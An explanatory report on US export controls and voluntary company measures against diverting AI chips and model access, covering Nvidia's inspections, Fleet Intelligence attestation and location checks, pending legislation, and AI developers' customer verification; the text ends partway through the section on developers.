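# Voluntary company measures against the diversion of AI chips and access to AI models

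## What diversion is and which company checks are voluntary

AI chips are processors built to train and run artificial intelligence models. American companies, especially Nvidia, design the most powerful ones, and since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to export them to China. Diversion occurs when such a chip, or access to it, passes from the declared and permitted user to someone barred by the law or the seller. In the classic case, a firm in Southeast Asia buys a server containing these chips and secretly ships it to a buyer in China.

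Chip suppliers, server makers, cloud companies and AI developers check their customers to prevent diversion. Export law requires some of these checks, and companies have adopted others on their own. A check or promise is a voluntary measure if it went beyond what the law required of the company when the company adopted it. The adoption date matters because in November 2026 the US government made some of its recommendations legally binding.

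### Chips, rented computing and hosted models

Diversion of hardware is ordinary smuggling. Someone gives the seller a false end user or address, and the goods end up with a barred buyer. The seller almost always has to prevent this before shipment, because it can't recall the hardware once the barred buyer has it.

A barred company can also use chips over a network without moving them. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) describes this remote access as the use of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving any hardware, software or technology. In this form of diversion, a permitted company rents the chips and passes the capacity to a barred one, or the barred company rents them under a name that hides its ownership. The cloud company still has the hardware and can cut the customer off once it finds out.

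Customers of a hosted model send questions through an app or a programming interface, and the developer's servers return answers. The customers never receive the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A barred user can get access through a borrowed account, a reseller, or a connection that disguises the user's country. The user can then use the answers directly or collect them in bulk to train their own model, which is called distillation. The developer can quickly close the account, but the user keeps the answers already collected.

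Export law developed around goods and fits remote access to computing power and AI models badly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS similarly held that foreigners could use software on a US server remotely without an export taking place, so long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A hosted AI model looks much like that kind of software.

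### One server, from designer to tenant

Suppose a server with eight Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual kind of AI chip) ends up in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Nvidia designs the chips, has a foundry make them, and sells them to a server maker, so its contract is with the server maker. Nvidia may well know who the final buyer of a large order is, and it can always ask, but the answer it gets is someone else's declaration.

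The server maker, which assembles the machine, knows the delivery address if it sells straight to the data centre company, and can send someone to look at the building. If it sells to a distributor, it may know much less, and there may be no end user yet when the goods ship. The model customer questionnaire in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) allows for this by letting a buyer declare that it will use the goods itself, hold them as stock, resell them to a named customer, or rent out their computing power. The distributor deals with the actual purchaser and sees who pays and where the boxes go, but it earns its margin only if the sale goes through.

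The owner of a data centre, the operator of its servers and the user of the computing power can be separate companies. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. The site owner sees the racks, the visitors and the electricity bill, while the operator has the tenant's contract and can watch how the tenant uses the machines. But if the tenant is, for example, a Singaporean company training models for somebody else, the operator's contract may name only that company.

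So four contracts can lie between the chip designer and the tenant. The designer has the scarce product, but the company at the other end of the chain knows who the tenant is. Most customer checks are meant to pass that information back up the chain. Some do this through documents, such as an end-use certificate, which is the buyer's signed statement of who will use a product, where and for what, or contract terms that each buyer must impose on the next. These documents are only as reliable as the least honest company that signed them. Governments can also approach companies at the bottom of the chain directly. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Malaysia was advising data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Singapore-based Megaspeed.

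### The US rules from 2022 to November 2026

The controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations. They cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A change of user or use can count as a transfer. A company that needs a licence can apply to BIS, which grants or refuses it.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on advanced AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. BIS later said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". A year after the first controls, it added rules to stop buyers from getting around them. It extended licensing to 43 countries to counter transshipment, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. From 17 November 2023, it also required a licence for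 sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. The regulations group the embargoed countries as Country Group D:5, which has 22 members, including Russia and Iran.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration folded this headquarters rule into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme, and on 13 May BIS published its guidance on diversion. The guidance adds eleven red flags, which are facts about a customer or order that should prompt further questions before a sale. One is a customer that never bought such chips before October 2022. Others are a home address with no other place of use, a website whose English and non-English versions differ in suspicious ways, a freight forwarder named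 as the final recipient, and a data centre whose operator cannot show that it has the power and cooling for the chips ordered. The last is a buyer that rents out computing power and does not or cannot affirm that its users are headquartered outside China. BIS also recommended steps such as checking when a customer was incorporated, obtaining an end-user certification, visiting the site or sending an independent auditor, and looking more closely at any data centre above 10 megawatts.

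In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on certain chips for China and Macau, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). One condition is that the final recipient runs "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters then asked whether the 2023 headquarters rule had lapsed along with the scheme that had absorbed it. BIS replied on 31 May that the rule still applied, but that genuine data centre operators could keep using the chips they had until further notice (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026).

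The biggest change is the remote-access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. (Under an executive order, the US government now calls AI "Super Intelligence".)

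Its central provision requires a company to have a licence to supply advanced chips or servers to certain data centres outside the United States. The requirement applies if the company has "knowledge" that the data centre gives, or will give, firms with headquarters or parents in Macau or the D:5 countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. This is measured in total processing performance (TPP), which is twice a chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions a second, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, counting each multiply-and-add as two, so its TPP is 1,979 times 8, or 15,832. The limit is 12 million, added up across the chips at one data centre or at several linked ones. A modest cluster can exceed it. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the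 number needed at 758 H100s, or 334 of the newer B200s.

The rule also covers chips already installed. If a foreign data centre lawfully installs its servers and later starts renting more than the limit to Chinese firms, the change of use requires a licence, even though no machine has moved. Data centres that were already serving such firms on a significant scale before publication have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and notes that a pending application is not enough. It also notes that BIS has not defined the "significant volume" that triggers the deadline, and that it is unclear whether an operator must add together the capacity it rents to separate restricted customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems,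 the software that picks products or posts for online shops and social media.

BIS also now requires a licence for shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers more likely than most countries to be places where chips are diverted. Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the date, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also reports a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

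### What "knowledge" means

Much of this depends on what a seller knows, and the legal definition of knowledge is meant to stop sellers from protecting themselves by not asking. The definition, as quoted in a post on NYU's compliance and enforcement site, covers variants such as "reason to know" and includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. Under the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes, officials may infer such awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or from "willful avoidance of facts". A distributor who notices that a newly founded trading company wants 400 servers and decides not to ask why may therefore have knowledge in the legal sense, even without knowing what the servers are for.

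The November rule goes further for data centres. A supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled from Macau or a D:5 country. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the barred use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. A missing answer can therefore be enough to establish knowledge, whereas an official previously had to point to facts that the seller ignored.

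### Why people disagree about the controls

BIS argues that access to large amounts of computing power lets foreign rivals train models that help with weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation, so it makes little sense to block chip exports but let those rivals rent the chips elsewhere. Supporters outside government often add that chips are the one input to AI that China cannot yet make in sufficient quality and number. Opponents reply that the controls reduce American firms' sales, shield Chinese chipmakers from competition at home and push third countries towards other suppliers. They also object to the burden on lawful trade, and the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US government is itself divided. It eased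 some chip sales to China in January 2026 and tightened remote access in November, and WilmerHale reads the unusual credit to the Treasury and the National Security Council as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule. Much of the debate is about how soon Chinese firms could supply the same computing power at home, and whether the controls delay or hasten that.

### Required, recommended and chosen checks

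Company checks fall into three classes. The law requires some, either directly or because a seller cannot comply without them. For example, a seller must find out where a buyer's parent company is headquartered to comply with the headquarters rule. Official guidance lists others as red flags or good practice. Companies choose to do the rest, which neither the law nor guidance covers. The table sorts some examples into these classes before and after the November rule took effect.

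| Check | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether a chip buyer has its headquarters or parent in China | Required | Required |
| Asking a foreign data centre who its customers are and who owns them | In guidance, in a narrower form | Required in practice where the 12 million TPP limit could come into play |
| Telling the recipient that a later switch to a restricted use needs a licence | In guidance, as a general notice about licences | Required |
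| Visiting the data centre or sending an independent auditor | In guidance | In guidance |
| Returning months later to count the servers | Chosen | Chosen |
| Refusing hosted-model accounts to Chinese-owned firms | Chosen | Chosen, with the exception discussed below |

The checks in official guidance are voluntary in that BIS only "encourages" companies to consider them, and a company breaks no rule by skipping a site visit. But if a seller notices one of BIS's published red flags in a sale and ships anyway, investigators can use that as evidence of conscious disregard, which falls under the legal definition of knowledge. The guidance can therefore affect a company's liability even though it is not itself law.

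Asking who rents the chips has moved through all three classes. In 2024, a server maker that asked a cloud company about its tenants was doing so voluntarily, on the usual reading of BIS's 2009 opinion. In May 2025 the question became an official red flag, but only for users headquartered in China. In November 2026 a rule began requiring suppliers to be able to answer it with records, and that rule also covers the other D:5 countries, Macau, and indirect ownership. A supplier that first asks in December 2026 about the tenants of a large data centre in Johor is therefore obeying the law rather than taking a voluntary measure.

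BIS now maintains that the 2023 headquarters rule already covered chips for a data centre whose main user is a restricted company, which would mean that some of what looked like voluntary caution was late compliance with that rule. Practising lawyers are sceptical. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", the National Law Review mocks them at some length, and WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers to regulate remote access. The sceptics seem to have the stronger case, given the 2009 and 2014 opinions, though no court ruling on the point has surfaced so far.

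The law still leaves much to the companies. Chips in a US data centre have never been exported, so the November rule does not by its terms cover renting them to anyone, including a Chinese firm. It also does not set up a general check on users of hosted models, and it removed the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights. There is one exception, though its scope is uncertain. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reads the preamble as covering a data centre whose customer is not itself restricted but provides AI models to a restricted company. On that reading, the rule could cover a data centre in Malaysia that rents chips to an AI developer serving Chinese businesses, but not one in Virginia doing the same.

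## What chip suppliers and cloud companies have promised

Nvidia designs most of the chips that US export controls aim to keep out of China, so its promises matter more than any other supplier's. It began with paperwork and site visits, then released monitoring software, and in November 2026 told some customers they would have to run it.

### Certificates, inspections and the no-sale list

Nvidia's older measures are the usual ones in export compliance. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), the company's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that a global team evaluates possible sales, does due diligence and looks for red flags. The standard document at this stage is the end-use certificate. The certificate gives a supplier a name and address to check against company registers and earlier orders, and grounds to act against a buyer who lied, but it can't show where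 the goods went afterwards.

Inspections after delivery fill some of that gap. Nvidia's staff visit customers' data centres to check that the machines are there. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Huang said in autumn 2026 that Nvidia had studied the deployments of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for suspected diversion, and "counted every one" of the chips. Such a count shows only that the chips were at the sites the customer opened on the day of the visit. A dishonest customer with enough notice could move servers in beforehand, so a count is much more reliable if the inspectors come unannounced and record serial numbers.

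Nvidia also keeps an internal list of companies it won't sell to. Huang told the senators that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on the list after inspectors failed to get access to some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The list helps enforce the inspections, since a customer that refuses one can lose its supply. But Nvidia sells mainly to server makers, so the list only works if they and their distributors also refuse to sell to the companies on it.

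Nvidia has said that it provides service and support only for authorised products. Large clusters break down often, and their owners want replacement parts and engineers who know the machines, so refusing support makes a smuggled cluster more expensive to run. Its owner can still turn to independent repair firms.

It is unclear when Nvidia adopted each of these four measures. BIS recommended end-user certification and site visits in its guidance of May 2025, so the dates would help show whether Nvidia acted before that guidance or was following it.

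Huang testified to the Senate that, as far as he believed, Nvidia had never supplied controlled chips to a buyer that it thought was passing them on to China or was going to. This assurance is narrower than the legal test of knowledge, which also covers a seller who deliberately avoids asking, so it could be true even if Nvidia had broken the law.

### Fleet Intelligence, from option to condition

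In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that lets the owner of many GPUs monitor them from one dashboard. Nvidia presented it as a way to keep data centres running. The software tracks power use, temperature and errors, and helps operators find failing parts early. Customers could choose whether to install it. The company added that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

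Reuters had just reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated another use for the same software, a feature that could indicate which country a chip was running in (carried by The Standard as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*). An Nvidia official told Reuters that the feature would estimate location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

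The product, now named Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. According to a technical post by Nvidia, the customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent reads data from the GPUs and streams it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent can't change anything on the server, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can check what it collects.

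Nvidia's monitoring software could do little against smuggling because it is optional. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that operators could decline to take part. Operators with smuggled chips have the most reason to do so.

By early November 2026, Nvidia required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Enrolment remained voluntary elsewhere, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. It had not made clear whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status.

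### The shipment halt and the programme of 30 November

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Within about ten days, the press reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* credits the story to the Financial Times. Most of the halt is probably compliance rather than caution, because the new rule requires a licence for all four countries and a supplier without one has to stop. The halt would be voluntary only to the extent that it also covers buyers the rule exempts, such as data centres with a US parent company, and it is unclear from the reports whether it does.

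Nvidia has also advised neoclouds, the cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to keep Chinese clients to 49% of their business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. A ceiling just under half makes sense if the legal test is whether a restricted company is a data centre's main user, which is how BIS now reads its 2023 headquarters rule. It makes much less sense under the November rule, which sets an absolute limit of 12 million in total processing performance. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 49% of them to Chinese firms, those 4,900 chips add up to about 77.6 million, more than six times the limit. The data centre's supplier could therefore still need a licence even if the neocloud followed Nvidia's advice.

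On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to testify before three House committees, Nvidia announced a wider programme. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* summarises the press release. Neoclouds outside the United States must now use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia will continue its checks at customer sites after shipment. It will also apply the remote-access rule worldwide, and it supports legislation to give that rule a firmer basis in statute.

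Of these measures, only the Fleet Intelligence requirement is both new and voluntary. Nvidia made it compulsory for the neoclouds, though no rule obliged Nvidia to do so. The site checks were already under way, and applying the remote-access rule is a legal obligation.

Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties for neoclouds that fail to comply with the requirement, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted. It has also given no start date and has not explained how it will establish location during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The requirement applies only to neoclouds, so it doesn't cover a university, a distributor holding stock, or a trading company that buys 50 servers supposedly for its own use. Someone who wants to ship hardware to China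 could avoid the requirement by posing as one of these.

### Who oversees compliance inside Nvidia

Nvidia also changed its management. In November 2026 Huang resigned over his relationship with Alice Huang, a former top executive at Megaspeed, and returned 11 days later. While he was away, the board set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee of three directors. Nvidia said the committee would meet at least quarterly and hire independent experts, and that the trade compliance and national security teams would report directly to it as well as to the interim chief executive.

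Under its 30 November programme, Nvidia added a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence and national security, and had the chief security officer report directly to Huang. The vice president's team will assess the security risks of products, services and customers. Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles as it tightens checks* reported that the team's members will have government experience.

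The compliance officer's reporting line has drawn the most criticism. When Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, it said the new officer would report to a board committee, but a week later it said the officer would report to Huang and the board. Singh's *Nvidia is hiring compliance team as Huang prepares to face US lawmakers* quotes John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, who told Reuters that the role was "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive". Adrian Balfour of the advisory firm Envorso replied that such a double reporting line is "perfectly normal", according to Outlook India's *Nvidia Appoints Board-Level Chief Compliance Officer Amid US Export Control Scrutiny*.

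Balfour is right about general practice, but Nvidia's situation is unusual. The board's investigation of whether a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang was still open, and one of the customers in question had employed Alice Huang. An officer deciding whether to block such a customer needs to be able to bypass the chief executive, and reporting to the board allows that on paper. Whether this works will depend on details Nvidia hasn't published, such as who can dismiss the officer and whether Huang can overrule a refusal to sell.

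### How location verification works

Software can check a chip's location by first confirming which chip it is and that it is genuine, then measuring how quickly it responds to a computer in a known place.

The first step is attestation, in which a chip provides cryptographic proof of its identity and the state of its software. In Fleet Intelligence, the agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration. The GPU signs them with a key that only it holds, and a certificate links that key to Nvidia. An Nvidia service then compares the measurements with reference values the company recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. It works on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

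The second step relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server stops the clock. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance:

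maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in ms

Suppose the server is in Singapore and a customer declares that its chips are across the strait in Johor. If a chip replies after 10 ms, it is within 1,000 km of Singapore. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 ms even over a perfectly straight cable.

If the reply takes 60 ms, the chip could be up to 6,000 km away, a range that includes all of eastern China. But it could also be in Johor, behind a congested network or a cable that takes a long detour, so a long delay doesn't prove that the chip is far away. The test still suits its purpose fairly well, because a cheat can slow a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. An honest operator with a slow reply can improve the connection or ask for a closer server.

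The method gives only a rough location. A 1,000 km radius around Singapore includes all of peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra, so the method can show that a chip isn't in Shanghai but not which country it is in. Ruling out China is harder for chips near its border. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the border, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply came back within about 1.3 ms.

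The time the chip takes to sign also counts. If signing takes 30 ms and the server can't safely subtract it, the circle's radius grows by 3,000 km. Some designs might avoid this by letting ordinary software on the host computer reply quickly and having the chip sign something later. A smuggler could then leave a small computer in Johor to answer the timed messages and pass the signing requests on to a GPU in Shanghai. The timing is good evidence of the chip's location only if the chip itself must produce the timed answer.

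According to Reuters, Nvidia's feature uses both the chips' security functions and network delay, and is about as accurate as other internet services. If that means it estimates the most likely location, the standard is much weaker than the calculation above, because such estimates usually assume that nobody is trying to falsify the result.

### What Fleet Intelligence records

It is also doubtful whether the released product measures location at all. Nvidia's post of May 2026 explains attestation in detail but describes no timed exchange. The dashboard sorts machines into "compute zones", which Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines as groups of machines in similar places, such as a data centre, a state or a country. According to the guide, the operator assigns each machine to a zone. According to Nvidia's later *Inventory* documentation, the agent sends the zone to the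 service when the operator enrols the machine, and a machine without a zone appears as "Unassigned".

A compute zone is therefore a label that the operator supplies. If BIS audits a neocloud using such reports, it gets strong proof that a Blackwell chip is genuine, but only the operator's statement of where it is. Nvidia may well run the delay measurement separately, or add it for audits. Until Nvidia explains which it does, the claim that customers can "verify" location deserves some caution.

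Outsiders can check parts of the system. Intel sells a service, Intel Trust Authority, that verifies attestations from Nvidia's GPUs, and customers can run the verifier on their own machines. The verifier reduces dependence on Nvidia's servers, but according to Intel's documentation, it still gets reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

Even a correct location would not identify the user. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* gives the example of an operator that rents a server to a permitted customer and later gives somebody else access. The server stays in place, so every location check returns the same result. Fleet Intelligence can help against hardware smuggling, but for remote access the supplier still has to find out who the tenants are.

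### How many chips the software covers

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. It has not said how many GPUs the new requirement applies to, so outsiders cannot calculate what share this is. For scale, Nvidia says that Sharon AI, an Australian cloud company, is deploying up to 68,000 of its GPUs. In November 2025, the US government approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). These three customers alone could account for 138,000 GPUs. Nvidia's own cloud service runs on "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs.

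The worldwide total is certainly in the millions. If it were 5 million, the software would cover 2%. That comparison is a little unfair because many of those chips are in the United States, where the export controls don't apply to their location. Coverage among non-US neoclouds must be higher, and it should rise as the requirement takes effect.

The number is also a poor measure of diversion because the early users were volunteers. Lambda and IREN, which tested the software before its release, are established cloud companies that wanted to keep their machines running. A hundred thousand chips at companies like these are probably where their owners say they are. It would be more useful to know what share of the chips sold to little-known buyers in high-risk countries has sent a report in the past month.

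### The dispute over making it law

In August 2025, after politicians and commentators proposed putting kill switches in exported chips, Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that such features would give hackers a way in and create other weaknesses. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", the company wrote, as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Nvidia also has a commercial worry, because China's cybersecurity regulator called it in for questioning about whether its products contained backdoors, and customers in other countries might ask the same thing if the US government could find or disable their machines.

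The security argument is strong against kill switches. Hostile governments would target any remote command that could shut down a permitted data centre, and a single stolen key could do enormous damage. The argument is much weaker against location verification, which reports where a chip is but can't shut it down. Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could build location checks without compromising security. Nvidia now requires an open-source agent, which isn't a secret backdoor because the customer installs it knowingly.

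Supporters of a legal requirement want it to cover every exported chip and every supplier. Their bill, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in May 2025. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on covered chips before export, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" at the time of enactment, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Exporters would have to report violations such as disabled tracking. The department would also have to study further safeguards against theft and misuse, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Bill Foster, the act's House co-sponsor, argues that the necessary technical tools already exist.

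Much of the case for a law requiring chips to report is that it would make a missing report suspicious. A smuggler can take a chip offline or delete the reporting agent, and while enrolment is optional this is unremarkable, because most chips never report. If every exported chip had to report and a batch of 400 stopped a week after delivery to Johor, investigators would have a list of serial numbers and a buyer to visit. A law would also stop suppliers from dropping the requirement when public attention fades, and stop buyers from choosing whichever supplier requires the least.

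There are still reasonable objections to a general requirement. It would produce many false alarms, because data centres lose connections for innocent reasons and some customers with sensitive work keep their machines off the internet. The Hopper chips already in use can't attest through Fleet Intelligence. A requirement based on the techniques available on one date might also lock in a weak method, such as accepting a location that the operator typed in. The law's value would depend heavily on whether the Commerce Department requires a timed response from the chip itself.

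Nvidia has opposed other restrictions on chip sales, which makes its recent support for regulation harder to take at face value. In 2025 it led a lobbying effort against the Gain AI Act, which would have required suppliers to offer AI chips to US companies before selling them to China. In February 2026 it was resisting know-your-customer terms in its licences to sell H200 chips to China, according to a Reuters report cited in *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms* (Tahir, 2026). By the end of November it was endorsing a statute on remote access. It may have changed its mind or concluded that some law was coming anyway.

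The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March. By 11 November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026), but the version the House had passed had no comparable provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to put the measure into the joint text. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the negotiators had made only minimal changes and that Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. If the act becomes law around the end of December and keeps its 180-day deadline,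 location verification, now voluntary, would become mandatory in mid-2027 for the chips the act covers.

### Other suppliers and the large clouds

Nvidia's promises are a poor guide to those of other companies. AMD and Intel design competing chips, TSMC manufactures chips for other designers, and Dell and Super Micro build servers. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle rent out computing power on a large scale. All nine have to obey the same export rules, and BIS addresses the same guidance to them. There appears to be no systematic comparison of what they promise beyond that, and a company that gets less press attention than Nvidia may have equally strict checks.

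Nvidia's new requirement applies only to neoclouds based outside the United States. The four big American clouds are neither neoclouds nor based abroad, so it does not cover them, even for their data centres in Malaysia or Singapore. Fleet Intelligence monitors only Nvidia's hardware, so a buyer who wanted to avoid it could look for AMD chips instead, unless AMD introduces a similar requirement. The Chip Security Act would remove that option because it applies to covered chips from any manufacturer.

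Server makers hold records that Nvidia may lack. Bloomberg found Nvidia's Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre in November 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte then confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, but did not name the customer. Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, which reports this, adds that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs. A government could compare such a list with its own company registers and customs data. Press accounts of the 30 November programme mention no promise to provide one.

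A joint industry code could specify which companies pass on which records. Nvidia has said that it will work across the industry on the new cloud rules, and Huang told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for a partnership between industry and government. Neither statement mentions an existing code on diversion. This is weak evidence that no such code exists, since Huang would have had good reason to mention one if Nvidia had signed it.

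The Commerce Department also got commitments from the cloud companies G42 and Humain by making its approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and said that BIS would monitor compliance. The two companies accepted these terms to get a licence, so the measures are not voluntary, but unlike most of Nvidia's promises, they have a named outside body to check them.

| Company | Measure | Date | Class of check | Outside verification |
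|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Due diligence and end-use documents | Unclear | Partly required, partly in guidance | None announced |
| Nvidia | Site inspections after shipment | Start unclear; continuing in November 2026 | First visit in guidance, return visits chosen | None announced |
| Nvidia | No-sale list | Unclear | Chosen, unless the law already bars the sale | None announced |
| Nvidia | No support for diverted products | Unclear | Chosen | None announced |
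| Nvidia | Fleet Intelligence as an option | Announced December 2025, available May 2026 | Chosen | Public source code; Intel can verify attestations using Nvidia's reference data |
| Nvidia | Fleet Intelligence for new cloud partners in Southeast Asia | Reported early November 2026 | Chosen | None announced |
| Nvidia | Halt of server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries | Reported late November 2026 | Mostly required | None announced |
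| Nvidia | Board committee on export controls | November 2026 | Chosen | Committee to hire independent experts |
| Nvidia | Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the US | 30 November 2026 | Chosen by Nvidia, compulsory for the neoclouds | BIS audits, by a method not yet explained |
| G42 and Humain | Security and reporting conditions | November 2025 | Required by licence | BIS monitoring |

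## What AI developers have promised about access to their models

No general rule in US law requires AI developers to find out who uses their hosted models. Sanctions bar developers from serving some places, such as Cuba and North Korea. An export order also restricted two models from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, for just over two weeks in June 2026. Most other steps developers take to keep out barred users are voluntary, including turning away Chinese companies.

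### What each check can establish

A developer usually lists the countries it serves and uses the internet address of each request to work out where it comes from. Anthropic treats every country it hasn't listed as unsupported, according to 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026). A virtual private network (VPN) can defeat the address check by sending traffic through a computer somewhere else, so a user in Shanghai can appear to be in Tokyo. CNA reported in 2025 that some people in China used VPNs to reach ChatGPT and Claude. A developer could refuse all known VPN addresses, but that would also block many permitted customers who use VPNs for security.

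Payment details and phone numbers also indicate a customer's country. Anthropic has told customers that their billing address must match the country of their card and be in a supported location. These checks show that someone with a card or number from a permitted country took part in the sign-up, but that person may be a reseller who pays for a hundred accounts and passes them on.

Identity documents are harder to fake. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user who gets a verification request needs an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic refuses scans, digital IDs and temporary paper IDs. If the document is genuine and the face matches, the developer knows that a particular person was present at the check, but not who will use the account afterwards. A passport also gives its holder's nationality,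 but not where the holder lives or works. In Russia, intermediaries have paid people from other former Soviet countries to pass the check in place of the real account holders, according to CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026).

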